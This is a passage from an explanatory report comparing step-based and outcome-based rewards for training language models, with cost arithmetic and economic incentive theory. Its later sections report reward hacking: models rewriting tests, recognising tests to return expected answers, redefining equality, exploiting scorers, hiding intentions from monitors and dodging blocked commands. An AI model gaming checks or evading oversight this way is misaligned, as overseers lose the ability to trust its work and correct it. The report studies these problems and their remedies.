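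Finding errors is harder when a model acts on a computer or in a simulated world. On a set of agent tasks, the same GPRM scorer found the earliest wrong step in 54% of failed attempts, while GPT-4.1, an older general model, found it in 28% with a simple prompt. *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents* (2026) tested how well systems identify wrong actions by agents that operate a computer through its screen. The best scored 40.1 out of 100 on a measure that combines how many of the wrong actions a system finds with how often the actions it flags are wrong. ProcessBench measures something different, so its scores aren't directly comparable with these.

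## Estimating how much the model learns from each kind of check

The number of attempts needed in training, m in the cost formula, depends on how much the model learns from each check. An outcome reward is one number for a whole attempt, so it doesn't show which steps led to it. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem.

Suppose a task has ten steps and the answer is right only if every step is right. If the model gets each step right half the time, independently of the others, one attempt in 1,024 succeeds. If it gets each step right 90% of the time, 35% of attempts succeed.

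When training compares each attempt's reward with the group average, the model learns nothing from a group whose attempts all earn the same reward. With 16 attempts in a group and a 50% chance of getting each step right, 98% of groups contain no successes. At 90% a step, nearly every group contains both successes and failures. At 99%, about a fifth of groups contain only successes, so the model learns nothing from those either.

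The earlier equation for comparing two success rates can show how much more a step check reveals. Suppose the model sometimes uses a habit that prevents a fifth of its mistakes at one of the ten steps. The table gives the attempts of each kind, with and without the habit, that it takes for the difference in average reward to equal two standard errors:

| Chance of getting each step right | Attempts that succeed | Attempts needed, checking results | Attempts needed, checking that step | Ratio |
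|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 225,000 | 196 | 1,150 |
| 90% | 35% | 30,400 | 1,640 | 19 |
| 99% | 90% | 205,000 | 17,800 | 12 |

The habit affects the result only when the other nine steps are right, and mistakes at those steps add noise. For a very small improvement in a task of n steps, each right with probability q, the ratio is:

(1 − qⁿ) ÷ (qⁿ⁻¹ × (1 − q))

As q approaches 1, the ratio falls to n, which is ten here. The earlier cost example assumed that checking steps reduces the number of attempts to a tenth, so it used the smallest advantage this calculation allows.

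In that example, producing an attempt and checking its result costs $0.02. Having people check all ten steps raises the cost to $5.01, so it lowers the training bill only if it cuts the number of attempts by a factor of more than 250. It does so only when the model gets fewer than about 60% of steps right, a rate at which about six attempts in 1,000 succeed. Having a machine check the steps brings the cost to $0.11 per attempt, so it has to cut the number of attempts by a factor of only 5.5. Human step labels are therefore most useful while the model is weak, and checking results becomes more cost-effective as the model improves.

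The calculation probably exaggerates the advantage of checking steps, because it assumes that step checks are always correct and that all questions are equally hard. Real training sets include easier questions, on which a weak model can start learning from outcome rewards.

### What the 2022 and 2023 comparisons measured

Uesato and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter model on school mathematics. One version started from five worked examples and learned from its own solutions that reached the right answer. Another learned to imitate human-written solutions, which the team counted as feedback on the process. With a majority vote over 96 solutions each, their final-answer error rates were similar, at 23.5% and 22.3%. The first version needed one to four tokens of human-provided labels per question, while the second needed hundreds.

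Their reasoning differed more. When the first version got the right answer, its solution contained a wrong step 19.8% of the time, compared with 11.4% for the second.

The paper's best-known result is a fall in this reasoning error from 14.0% to 3.4%, but those figures don't compare two rewards. The 14.0% came from another team's larger model. The 3.4% came from a model that had first imitated human solutions and then trained with a scorer that had learned only from result labels. The table compares versions that all used a scorer to choose among 96 solutions:

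| Starting point | What training rewarded | Final-answer error | Reasoning error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five worked examples | Right final answer | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Five worked examples | Scorer trained on results | 13.8% | 5.5% |
| Human-written solutions | No further training | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human-written solutions | Right final answer | 14.2% | 3.7% |
| Human-written solutions | Scorer trained on results | 12.7% | 3.4% |
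| Human-written solutions | Scorer trained on steps | 12.9% | 3.8% |

After the model had imitated human solutions, the choice of reward made almost no difference to its reasoning error, which was 3.7%, 3.4% and 3.8% for the three rewards. Each figure could be anywhere from about 0% to 7%, depending on whether an error counts when only one rater reports it. The reward mattered more for the model that started from five examples, although the 12.4% is also very uncertain, ranging from 2.1% to 22.8%.

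A scorer trained on results improved reasoning, and its judgements agreed with human step labels more often (85% of the time) than with the result labels it had learned from (77%). The team suspected that recognising a wrong step was easier for the scorer than working out the answer. They warned that this might not apply where bad reasoning often leads to right answers, as it does on the hardest problems in ProcessBench.

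Step rewards also added little accuracy when the model made only one attempt. Its final-answer error was 34.4% after training with the step scorer, 35.0% after training on right answers and 31.2% after training with the scorer that learned from results. However, the step scorer learned from only 1,560 labelled solutions.

Lightman and colleagues had far more step labels and got a clearer result, but for picking answers rather than training the model. Their step scorer picked a right answer for 78% of a sample of competition problems. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) puts the gain over a scorer trained on results at about 8%, and estimates that getting the same gain from a bigger initial training run would have taken about eight times the computation. This is good evidence about picking, but it doesn't help estimate m.

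### DeepSeek-R1 and outcome rewards at scale

*DeepSeek-R1* (January 2025) describes R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek trained from a large language model using outcome rewards, without first showing it any worked solutions. A program rewarded the model for right answers and for putting its reasoning and answer in the required format. The share of problems it solved in one attempt on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Later models have scored higher.

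Training ran for 10,400 updates, each using 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, for a total of about 5.3 million attempts. At the earlier price of $0.50 per label, paying people to check just ten steps in each attempt would have cost about $27 million.

The company had also tried step scorers and gave three reasons for dropping them:

- It is hard to define a step in general reasoning.
- It is hard to tell whether a step is correct. Labels from models may not be good enough, and human labelling doesn't scale.
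- A model used as a step scorer leads to reward hacking, and retraining it takes more computation and complicates the system.

DeepSeek found step scorers useful for ranking finished solutions, but judged their benefits in large-scale training to be small compared with the extra computation. It gives no accuracy figures for these attempts and cautions that their failure doesn't rule out the approach. The result is therefore strong evidence that outcome rewards can be enough, but only weak evidence of how they compare with step rewards.

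The starting model made a large difference. In DeepSeek's early experiments, models with 7 and 16 billion parameters did not improve meaningfully on AIME and tended to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer. Models with 32 billion parameters or more did improve. That fits the arithmetic above, since a model has to succeed sometimes before it can learn anything from an outcome reward. Size wasn't the only factor, because a 7-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics later reached 22.3% on AIME 2024 after about 10,000 updates, compared with 7.9% for the standard version, which was trained without this method.

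Smaller models probably learned more from copying a stronger model than they would have from either kind of reward. A model with 32 billion parameters scored 47.0% on AIME after more than 10,000 updates with outcome rewards. Another model of that size scored 72.6% after learning to imitate solutions written with DeepSeek-R1. A developer with access to a stronger model's solutions should consider imitation before paying for a long training run with rewards.

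R1-Zero's reasoning was also hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. Its reward didn't depend on whether a person could follow the reasoning, so DeepSeek added training stages to make R1 more readable.

### Rewarding progress instead of correctness

An overseer can also reward each step for how much it raises the chance of success, which *VinePPO* estimates with restarts. The paper reports that most steps make no difference to that chance, so an outcome reward rewards or penalizes many steps that did not affect the result. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) gives the example of a proof, where choosing the right lemma may matter more than words needed only for grammar.

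The usual alternative to restarts is to train a second network to predict the reward. In the VinePPO experiments, that network often failed to distinguish promising steps from unproductive ones, and restarts gave better results on several sets of math problems. But restarts take a lot of computation. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment, also warns that feeding text back to a model may not restore its exact internal state, and recommends measuring how much the results vary between identical restarts.

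If each step's reward is the change in the model's chance of success, the rewards always add up to the final result minus the chance at the start. Suppose the model's chance of solving Jo's problem is 0.9 at the start and after steps 1 and 2. The backwards subtraction in step 3 lowers it to 0.6, and dropping the minus sign in step 4 raises it to 1. The step rewards are then 0, 0, −0.3, +0.4 and 0, which add up to 0.1, or 1 − 0.9. The chance at the start is the same for every attempt at a question, so the totals rank attempts exactly as an outcome reward would. However, the largest step reward goes to step 4, which hides the mistake made in step 3.

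Rewarding the chance itself, instead of the change in it, doesn't have this property. A model could restate the question and receive another 0.9 for a step that achieves nothing. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) proved in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that rewarding the change preserves the best behaviour, whichever model supplies the estimates. They also constructed a task in which rewarding the chance itself leads to behaviour that loses at least a third of the maximum reward.

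Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Rewarding Progress* that a model's own chances of success add nothing to the outcome reward on average, because the training method already uses them implicitly. Restarts can make the estimates less noisy, but they don't change what the reward favours. The team therefore measured progress with a second model, called a prover.

The prover should be neither too weak nor too strong. Suppose a useful step raises the trained model's chance of success from 5% to 10%. If the prover is the same model but gets four tries and needs only one right answer, its chance rises from 19% to 34%, so the step's reward is 0.16 instead of the 0.05 it would be with one try. With 100 tries, the prover almost always succeeds with or without the step, so the reward is only 0.006.

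Setlur and colleagues trained a scorer to predict this progress and added its scores to the outcome reward when training models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. The models' accuracy on competition mathematics was more than seven percentage points higher than with outcome rewards alone, and they needed about a sixth of the iterations to reach the same accuracy. The 2-billion-parameter model was the best prover for both, so a weaker model can help train a stronger one. A progress reward can encourage the useful steps in a failed attempt, while an outcome reward discourages them all, and this seems to have kept the models' solutions more varied.

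Setlur and colleagues note that earlier automatic step scorers had improved training by only 1% to 2%, so their result was a large advance in 2024. Still, a sixfold saving is less than the tenfold saving in the cost example, and would reduce the attempts from 100,000 to about 16,700. At $0.11 each, those attempts would bring the training bill to $1,833 instead of $2,000, and building the scorer would almost certainly cost more than the $167 saved. A progress scorer is easier to justify when attempts are expensive or the higher accuracy is worth paying for.

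### Direct comparisons from 2026

*Reward Granularity in RLVR* (Palandye, Glick and Kaul, 2026) compared the two kinds of reward by training the same small model, with half a billion parameters, on the same school mathematics questions with the same settings. The process reward was the share of steps whose calculations matched a reference solution, with a penalty for writing far too many steps. The model's accuracy on 1,319 test questions was 63.7% with the process reward and 53.8% with the outcome reward.

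The ten-point gap is too large to be due to the choice of test questions, but it comes from a single very small model. The process reward also needed a worked solution for every question, while the outcome reward needed only the answer. The last calculation in a solution often produces the answer, so the process reward also partly measured the result. The untrained model scored 33.1%, but it had to answer without writing out any reasoning, so improvements over that figure don't show how much training helped.

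On 45 questions, the team judged 22% of the reasoning valid after training with process rewards and 40% after training with outcome rewards, although the study's abstract attributes better reasoning to process rewards. The process-trained model's solutions also differed more in length from the reference solutions. With so few questions, the difference in validity could be partly due to chance, but these figures don't support the idea that rewarding matched calculations teaches sound reasoning.

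Mixed rewards did not always help. Palandye and colleagues got 49.3% with a reward weighted 10% on process and 90% on outcome, worse than with either reward alone. *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity* (2026) found that a mixed reward did help on one kind of logic task, in which a model has to work back from observations to an explanation. Training with outcome rewards alone made the model worse at these tasks, and giving 20% of the weight to matching steps reversed the decline.

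Step rewards have also helped agents that analyse data. In *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026), a model trained with them reached 78.7% and 64.8% on two benchmarks, ahead of one trained with outcome rewards only. The main difference was how long training remained useful. After 200 updates, the model trained with outcome rewards was making less varied choices and its reward had stopped rising, while the model trained with step rewards kept more variety and its reward continued to rise. That suggests the ratio of attempts needed may depend on how long training lasts, because a model that has stopped exploring can't catch up just by making more attempts.

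Tsao, Wagenmaker and Levine found a cheaper way to get step rewards for robots. In *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL* (2026), they trained a classifier to distinguish the situations and actions in successful attempts from those in failed ones. Each step earns a bonus proportional to:

log(frequency in successful attempts ÷ frequency in failed attempts)

If a robot grips a cup by the handle in 60% of successful attempts and 20% of failed ones, the logarithm of the ratio is log 3, or about 1.1. A cap keeps any single bonus from becoming too large. With these bonuses, training a pretrained robot controller took roughly half as long as with outcome rewards alone, and the robots learned some tasks on which outcome rewards had failed.

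This method needs no step labels, so even a twofold saving can make it worthwhile. But it can't supply information that the results don't contain. If the backwards subtraction is as common in solutions with right answers as in those with wrong ones, its bonus is zero.

### When results contain as much information as steps

These experiments don't show whether outcome rewards need more attempts because they contain less information or because training methods use them badly. Jia and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, learning from results requires at most polynomially more data than learning from steps. The extra factor grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of steps, such as its square or cube, instead of doubling with each additional step.

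Their theorem concerns a fixed record of N attempts. Each attempt has H steps and a label giving the total of its step rewards, but not the individual rewards. The learner considers a set of possible step scorers and picks the one whose scores add up most closely to the recorded totals. It can then use those scores to judge a new way of behaving. The error in the predicted average reward is at most about:

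H^(3/2) × √(C × log(M ÷ δ) ÷ N)

M is the number of possible scorers, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. C measures coverage, which is how well the record represents the new behaviour. For each situation and action, the coverage ratio is how often the new behaviour leads to them divided by how often they appear in the record. C is the largest of these ratios.

Suppose the recorded attempts make the right choice half the time at each of ten steps, and the new behaviour makes it 90% of the time. If the situation at each step doesn't depend on earlier choices, C is 0.9 ÷ 0.5, or 1.8. The ratio for a whole attempt with ten right choices is 1.8¹⁰, or about 357. Jia and colleagues proved that learning from result labels need only depend on the smaller number. Researchers had expected it to depend on the larger one because result labels apply to whole attempts.

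Errors in the step scores can cancel, so a scorer could mark one step too high and another too low and still get the total right. To see why this does little harm, suppose many attempts pass through the same situation halfway. Some reach it by route A and others by route B, and they continue by route C or route D. What happens next depends only on the current situation, so the record contains all four combinations.

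Let a and b be the scorer's errors on the two first-half routes, and c and d its errors on the two second-half routes. If it predicts the totals well, then a + c, a + d, b + c and b + d are all close to zero. So a and b must be nearly equal, and c and d must both be close to −a. The scorer may rate every first half too high and every second half too low, but the errors cancel whichever routes the new behaviour combines. The full proof applies this argument at every step. C limits how often the new behaviour can reach situations that are too rare in the record for the argument to work.

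The theorem assumes that the result label is the sum of the step rewards the overseer cares about. For Jo's problem, that label would show that four of the five steps were correct, but not which four. An answer key shows only that the final number was right, so the theorem doesn't help an overseer who wants valid reasoning but has only an answer key to check it with.

The assumption about coverage is also hard to meet in ordinary text. If a situation includes everything written so far, two different beginnings never lead to the same one. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that when each token counts as a step, C becomes essentially as large as the ratio for whole attempts. Standard guarantees for step rewards also depend on C, so the two kinds of reward may still be equally hard to learn from, but learning from either could take an impractical number of attempts.

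Poor coverage also explains why the theorem doesn't contradict the task in which one attempt in 1,024 succeeds. A model that always succeeds gets every step right 1,024 times as often as the recorded attempts do, so C is at least 1,024. Step checks avoid the problem in that example because, unlike an answer key, they can reward each correct step even after an earlier mistake.

*Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) extends the analysis to a model that keeps making new attempts while it learns. With good coverage, the guarantee for its method of learning from results requires about H times as many attempts as the guarantee for a comparable method of learning from steps. The paper also constructs two-step tasks in which the number of attempts needed grows exponentially with the number of unknown quantities in the reward when the model learns from results,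 but only with the square of that number when it learns from steps. The two kinds of reward are therefore not always equally informative.

Even where the theorem applies, the polynomial factors affect the cost. The error bound grows with H^(3/2) and shrinks with the square root of N, so keeping it constant takes a number of attempts proportional to H³. Going from one step to ten could therefore require up to 1,000 times as many attempts. The real increase may be much smaller, but in the cost example, the difference between a factor of five and a factor of six can change the choice.

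The theorems also deal only with the number of attempts and leave out what each check costs. If both rewards needed the same number of attempts, training would be cheaper with result checks at $0.02 each than with step checks at $0.11 by machine or $5.01 by people. If rewarding results took ten times as many attempts, result checks would cost $0.20 for each attempt that step checking would need, which is more than the machine but still far less than people. An overseer can estimate this ratio by training the same model both ways on a small set of questions and counting the attempts each takes to reach the same accuracy. The ratio changes as the model improves, so the trial is worth repeating from a later version.

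## Checking whether rewards for results will be gamed

A cheap result check is worth using only if doing the work well is the easiest way to pass it. If the model finds an easier way, the overseer's savings on measurement are offset by faults in the finished model, which the cost formula counts in e. Employers have long had this problem with piece rates, and economists have worked out when to expect it and how much to weaken the incentive in response.

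### When a weaker incentive is better

A homeowner hires a contractor to rebuild her kitchen. She can easily tell whether he finishes on time but can't measure how carefully he works, and a carelessly built kitchen is worth nothing to her. Holmström and Milgrom proved in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991) that she should pay a fixed price with no bonus for finishing on time, even if the contractor doesn't mind risk.

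In their model, the contractor will work some hours, say 40, without extra pay and doesn't mind how he divides them between speed and detail. Under a fixed price, he splits them as the homeowner asks. Any bonus for speed, however small, makes an hour spent on speed worth more to him than an hour on detail, so he spends all his time on speed and the kitchen is worthless.

The answer is this stark because each hour spent on speed comes straight out of the time for detail. For milder cases, Holmström and Milgrom derive a formula for the best rate of pay. If the worker doesn't mind risk and does some of both kinds of work, it reduces to:

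Best pay for a unit of measured work = B₁ − k × B₂

B₁ is the value to the employer of one more unit of measured work, and B₂ is the value of one more unit of unmeasured work. The worker drops k units of unmeasured work for each extra unit of measured work. Suppose B₁ and B₂ are both $1. The employer should pay $1 per unit of measured work if k is 0, $0.50 if k is 0.5, and nothing if k is 1. If measured work makes the unmeasured work easier, k is negative. At k = −0.5, the employer should pay $1.50, more than the measured work alone is worth.

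Shrinking every reward can leave training unchanged. To weaken the incentive, a developer has to give the measured part of the reward less weight relative to another reward, or limit how far training moves the model.

A measure that partly tracks what the employer wants can also cause trouble. Baker (1992) showed in *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement* that pay based on such a measure generally falls short of the best incentives, even for a worker who doesn't mind risk. Suppose a company pays a technician for each support ticket closed, and each unit of effort closes one ticket. Tickets are worth $2 each to the company on half the days and nothing on the other half, and the technician can tell which days are which. Effort E costs E²/2, as before.

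The best flat rate is $1 a ticket, the average value. The technician closes one ticket every day, and the surplus averages $0.50. If pay followed the real value, the technician would close two tickets on the useful days and none on the others, and the surplus would average $1. The ticket count is right on average, but paying by it loses half the possible surplus. A test suite has the same weakness if some of its tests check things users need and others check things nobody cares about.

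### Quality under piece rates

Heywood, Siebert and Wei (2013), in *The Consequences of a Piece Rate on Quantity and Quality*, followed 59 student interns in Shenzhen who typed survey answers into a computer. For the first seven days, the interns earned a fixed daily wage. After that they earned 1.2 yuan per questionnaire, minus a fine for errors if a supervisor checked their work that day. A random draw put each intern in the morning shift, where supervisors checked half the workers each day, or the afternoon shift, where they checked a tenth. The researchers already had a corrected copy of the data, so a computer could count every error, including those supervisors never saw.

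| Workers checked each day | Errors, daily wage | Errors, piece rate | Words a day, daily wage | Words a day, piece rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.54% | 3.69% | 14,200 | 15,900 |
| 50% | 3.54% | 3.37% | 11,300 | 12,200 |

The piece rate led to more errors under light checking, as the theory predicts, and to fewer under heavier checking with the same fine. Both changes are small, but the difference between them is statistically significant.

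Heavier checking took up supervisors' time and was also associated with lower output. Under the piece rate, the heavily checked interns typed about 23% fewer correct words than the others. Most of that gap existed before the fines began, and Heywood and colleagues suspect that checks with no effect on pay had discouraged workers. The time of day could also explain some of the gap, because only the morning shift had heavy checks.

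Workers sometimes maintain quality even when they have little reason to expect a fine. In *Carrots that Look Like Sticks*, Al-Ubaydli, Andersen and colleagues (2012) hired 66 temporary workers to pack fundraising letters. Some earned $9 an hour, and the rest earned $8 an hour plus $0.20 per envelope. Both groups packed about 13 or 14 envelopes an hour. In a tedious record-keeping task, the workers on the piece rate made 0.20 errors per envelope, compared with 0.49 for the others, although their piece rate depended only on the number of envelopes.

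Al-Ubaydli and colleagues attribute this to the workers not knowing how closely they were being watched. An employer who counts each worker's envelopes probably checks other things too, so the piece rate made workers more careful. The piece-rate workers also earned about $1.60 an hour more and might have taken more care in return, but a separate experiment on higher pay and a laboratory experiment pointed towards the first explanation.

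Among other studies, Al-Ubaydli and colleagues list three in which quality held up under piece rates, including Lazear's study of Safelite, and two in which it fell. They point out that researchers need good data on quality to study it, and an employer with that data can also enforce it, as Safelite did by making installers replace broken windscreens. The published studies may therefore understate how much piece rates lower quality in jobs where nobody can measure it well.

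This kind of bluff is less useful to a developer. Temporary workers packed envelopes for two days and never found out which mistakes went unnoticed, but a model makes many thousands of attempts and learns from its rewards which faults go unpunished.

### A theorem about gaming

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply Holmström and Milgrom's theory to AI. They conclude that reward hacking is what one should expect from optimising against any limited evaluation, and not a bug that developers can patch. Their main proof starts from four assumptions:

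- The quality of the work has several dimensions, such as accuracy and clarity.
- The evaluation covers fewer dimensions than the work has.
- The model's behaviour responds to the evaluation.
- The model has limited resources to divide between the dimensions.

They also assume that the model behaves as if it were maximising a weighted sum of the qualities. If the overseer values a quality at w and the reward values it at r, its weight in that sum is:

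λr + (1 − λ)w

λ, which runs from 0 to 1, measures how far the reward drives the model's behaviour, as opposed to what the overseer wants. The reward gives an unmeasured quality no weight (r = 0), so the model gives it a weight of only (1 − λ)w, where w is the weight the overseer gives it. The distortion index, D, is the model's weight divided by w. Qualities with a high D tend to get too much effort, and those with a low D too little.

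Suppose the overseer gives two qualities a weight of 1 each but measures only one. The reward gives the measured quality a weight of 1, and λ is 0.5, so the model gives the measured quality a weight of 1 and the other 0.5. The model has 100 units of effort, and the output of each quality is the square root of the effort spent on it.

The model gains most when another unit of effort adds the same to its weighted sum on either side. The gain from more effort on a square root is 1 ÷ (2√effort), so this happens when:

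1 ÷ (2√e₁) = 0.5 ÷ (2√e₂)

That makes √e₁ twice √e₂, so e₁ is four times e₂ and the effort splits 80 to 20. The overseer would have preferred an even split. The value of the work falls by about 5%, from √50 + √50 = 14.14 to √80 + √20 = 13.42.

The loss grows quickly if the reward has a stronger hold on the model:

| λ | Effort on the measured quality | Effort on the other quality | Loss of value |
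|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 80 | 20 | 5% |
| 0.9 | 99 | 1 | 23% |
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 29% |

An overseer who measures everything can still distort the work by valuing some qualities too much and others too little. If human raters are too fond of agreeable answers, the reward might be based on values of 2 for agreeableness and 0.5 for accuracy, when both should be 1. With λ at 0.5, the weights are 1.5 and 0.75, and the effort again splits 80 to 20. Wang and Huang explain language models' flattery this way.

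They recommend calculating D before deployment, by asking experts how much each quality matters and testing how much the reward responds to it. This could help an overseer decide which qualities to check first. They also state that a measured quality gets too much effort only if its D is above 1, but in the worked case D is exactly 1 and effort still rises from 50 to 80. An overseer should therefore compare the D values with each other, not with 1.

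### Which assumptions carry the argument

Wang and Huang's conclusion depends mostly on the second assumption, which they state too broadly. Their proof requires only that some quality has no effect on the reward, but they argue that an overall score leaves nearly every quality uncontrolled because it is a single number. In the worked case, the sum of the two qualities is also a single number, and rewarding it leads to the ideal 50–50 split.

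The same point weakens their prediction about agents, because a mistake in combining tools often spoils the final result, and a test of the result then catches it without a separate check. They assume that many pairs of tools add a quality to check, such as whether the model uses one tool's output correctly in the other. With one quality for each tool and one for every pair, 10 tools bring 55 qualities and 20 tools bring 210. An overseer who can make five checks per tool would cover 50 of the 55 but only 100 of the 210. The prediction is more convincing for side effects that leave the result intact, such as deleting files unrelated to the task.

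If better reasoning improves both accuracy and clarity, an overseer who rewards accuracy also gets some clarity. This is the case of a negative k in Holmström and Milgrom's formula. Wang and Huang accept that it reduces the distortion, though it removes the distortion only if accuracy and clarity always improve together.

The size of the loss depends on how the qualities combine. If the value of the work is the product of the two qualities instead of their sum, the same 80–20 split reduces it from 50 to 40, a loss of 20%. If all the effort goes into one quality, the work is worth nothing, as with the careless kitchen. The theorem guarantees some loss but doesn't establish whether it is large enough to justify paying for a better measure.

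The main proof also treats the evaluation as fixed, so it covers a model that spends too little effort on clarity but not one that rewrites the tests. The most alarming cases of reward hacking involve this kind of tampering. Wang and Huang conjecture that a sufficiently capable model will put effort into making its work harder to evaluate, but they say they haven't proved this.

The argument applies to steps as well as results. If a step scorer checks the arithmetic in Jo's problem but not whether a pupil could follow the explanation, training will tend to neglect the explanation. Even an overseer who approves steps in advance can judge only the qualities visible at the time. The theorem therefore gives no reason to prefer steps to results. An overseer has to compare what each measure leaves out and how much each omission matters.

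### How often models game their tests

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) introduces a way to measure how often models cheat without reading every attempt. The researchers changed the tests in programming tasks to contradict the written specification. In one task, a function should count the numbers that meet a condition, and the correct count is 2, but the altered test requires 3. The researchers told models to put the specification first and not to modify the tests. Since an honest solution must fail the altered tests, the percentage of attempts that pass is the cheating rate.

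GPT-5, then a leading model, passed 76% of the altered tasks based on repairs to real software, but only 2.9% of those based on short programming problems. Some models rewrote the tests despite the instructions. Others wrote code that recognised the test and returned the expected answer, or redefined equality so that every comparison succeeded. Newer models have replaced all those tested, so these methods matter more now than the pass rates.

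The evaluator METR reported in 2025 that o3 and other leading models were cheating in increasingly sophisticated ways. According to Zhong and colleagues, the models' tricks included fooling the scoring program by altering the function that reads the time.

Rogero (2026) gives more recent figures in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a September overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of catastrophic risks from AI. METR found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to hack the reward in about 80% of attempts at an early version of one set of tasks. In June, the software company Cursor had a model review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 Max to repair software. The reviewing model classified 63% of the successful attempts as cases where Claude had looked up a known solution instead of working one out.

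Rogero reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model that METR had evaluated with the same set-up on its software tasks. On one task, it put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. METR did not consider the results a robust measure of what the model could do.

More capable models don't reliably cheat more or less than weaker ones. Zhong and colleagues found that more capable models generally cheated more, but newer Claude models cheated less than an older one. Rogero cites another benchmark, SpecBench, on which more capable models cheated less.

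These rates don't show which kind of reward caused the cheating, because the tests were run on finished models that differ in size, training data and much else besides their rewards. Instructions alone can also change the rate. On one set of altered tasks, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time with a loosely worded prompt and 1% with a strict one. Rogero also cites a benchmark that linked reinforcement learning to higher rates of reward hacking, but that finding concerns reinforcement learning in general. To separate the effects of the two rewards, a developer would have to train copies of one model with each kind of reward and give them the same tests.

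### When gaming spreads to other behaviour

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (Anthropic, November 2025) studies what else a model learns when it learns to hack its rewards. According to Rogero, learning to hack drastically increased other unwanted behaviour, including deception, disrupting monitoring and sabotaging safety research. Further training on human feedback removed this behaviour from casual conversations but not from more complex tasks.

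*Shallow Beliefs* reports an independent replication, which makes the finding more credible. An overseer who inspects only work like the training tasks will therefore underestimate e.

Anthropic had some success with a remedy called inoculation prompting, in which the developer tells the model during training that reward hacking is acceptable. The model is then following instructions when it hacks, which seems to stop the habit from spreading. This requires almost no extra measurement, but it doesn't stop the hacking. Rogero notes that researchers don't understand well why it works and have found gaps in it.

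### What the remedies cost

Better tests mostly add to the set-up cost. The automated repair that Gupta and Joshi describe cost about $0.33 per programming task. At that price, repairing the tests for the roughly 4,200 questions behind the running example's 100,000 attempts would cost about $1,400, compared with a training bill of $2,000. The repair didn't work on every task, and models may look for new gaps. Rogero reports that when Alibaba's Qwen team blocked certain actions on the code-sharing site GitHub, its agents tried other commands to get round the block.

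Hiding the tests takes almost no effort if they already exist. In Zhong and colleagues' experiments, it cut successful cheating to near zero, but models also did worse on the honest versions of the tasks. Giving models read-only access to the tests restored their performance on the honest versions, but didn't stop them from writing code that recognised a test. In training, the reward still depends on the hidden tests, so a model can learn what those tests miss by trial and error.

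Another simple remedy is to let the model stop and ask for human help instead of cheating. When Zhong and colleagues tested this, GPT-5's cheating rate on one set of tasks fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less. The option slightly reduced performance on ordinary tasks, and someone has to deal with the requests.

An overseer can also keep some checks out of the reward and use them only to detect gaming. If a careful reader examines 300 randomly chosen passing attempts and finds no gaming, the true rate is probably below 1%, because a rate of 1% would produce at least one case about 95% of the time. At $5 per attempt, that costs $1,500. If the reader notices only half the cases, the same assurance takes 600 attempts, which cost $3,000. The overseer has to repeat the check as the model changes, and ten rounds would cost $15,000 to $30,000. Impossible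 tasks are cheaper because nobody has to read the attempts, but they have to be truly impossible. Zhong and colleagues discarded 8.8% of one batch because the original repair or an unchanged program could pass.

Audits can affect the reward too, like the fines in Shenzhen. Suppose a successful hack earns 1, an honest failure earns 0, and a hack that an auditor catches earns −F. If the chance of being caught is p, hacking earns (1 − p) − pF on average. It is worse than failing honestly when:

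F > (1 − p) ÷ p

With p at 50%, a fine above 1 is enough, but at 10% it has to exceed 9. Fining a model costs nothing, so an overseer can audit less often and raise the fine. But rare, large fines make the reward noisier, and a large fine given by mistake does more damage to honest work.

Suppose half of the 100,000 attempts pass. Paying people to read a tenth of the passing attempts would cost $25,000, while using a machine to read all of them at $0.10 each would cost $5,000. Zhong and colleagues found that language models caught 86% to 89% of cheating on short programs but only 42% to 65% on larger software tasks. Even if the machine caught only 42% of cheating, the fine would need to be only about 1.4. But the model may learn to fool the auditor. Rogero warns that using a monitor of the model's written reasoning as part of the reward can teach the model to hide its intentions while it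 continues to hack.

Limiting how far training moves the model is the closest equivalent to a weaker incentive. The usual tool is the KL penalty that El Mansouri and colleagues studied. If training continues until the reward and the penalty balance, the final probability of each attempt is proportional to its starting probability times e^(R/β), where R is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty.

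Suppose 4% of a model's attempts at a question are honest successes, 1% are hacks and 95% fail. Honest successes and hacks both earn a reward of 1. With almost no penalty, training ends with 80% honest successes and 20% hacks. With the penalty's weight β at 0.5, it ends with about 22% honest successes and 6% hacks. The penalty reduces both in the same proportion.

The penalty is more useful when hacking earns more reward than honest work. If faulty tests give honest solutions a reward of only 0.5, a model trained with almost no penalty ends up producing only hacks. With β at 0.5, about 10% of the trained model's attempts are honest successes and 7% are hacks. The penalty doesn't raise the cost of checking, but it does raise a, the cost of producing an attempt, because the training program has to run the original model over every attempt.

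Holmström and Milgrom also show in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* that an employer can do better by giving the easily measured tasks to one worker and the others to a second, who gets weaker incentives. A developer could train one model to write code that passes tests and use another, which never trained on those tests, to write the documentation. The developer would have to pay for a second model, and this works only for tasks that can be separated. Speed and care in writing the same piece of code, for example, have to come from the same model.

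## Checking whether rewards for steps will be gamed

An overseer who can't trust a result check may reward the steps instead, usually with a step scorer. The scorer was the cheapest option in the running example, but it can stop being cheap if the model learns to exploit its mistakes.

### Adding up scores rewards padding

Suppose a scorer gives each step a mark between 0 and 1, and the training program adds up the marks. A clear solution with four steps at 0.95 scores 3.8. A rambling one with ten steps at 0.8 scores 8.0, although each step is worse. Any extra step with a mark above zero raises the total.

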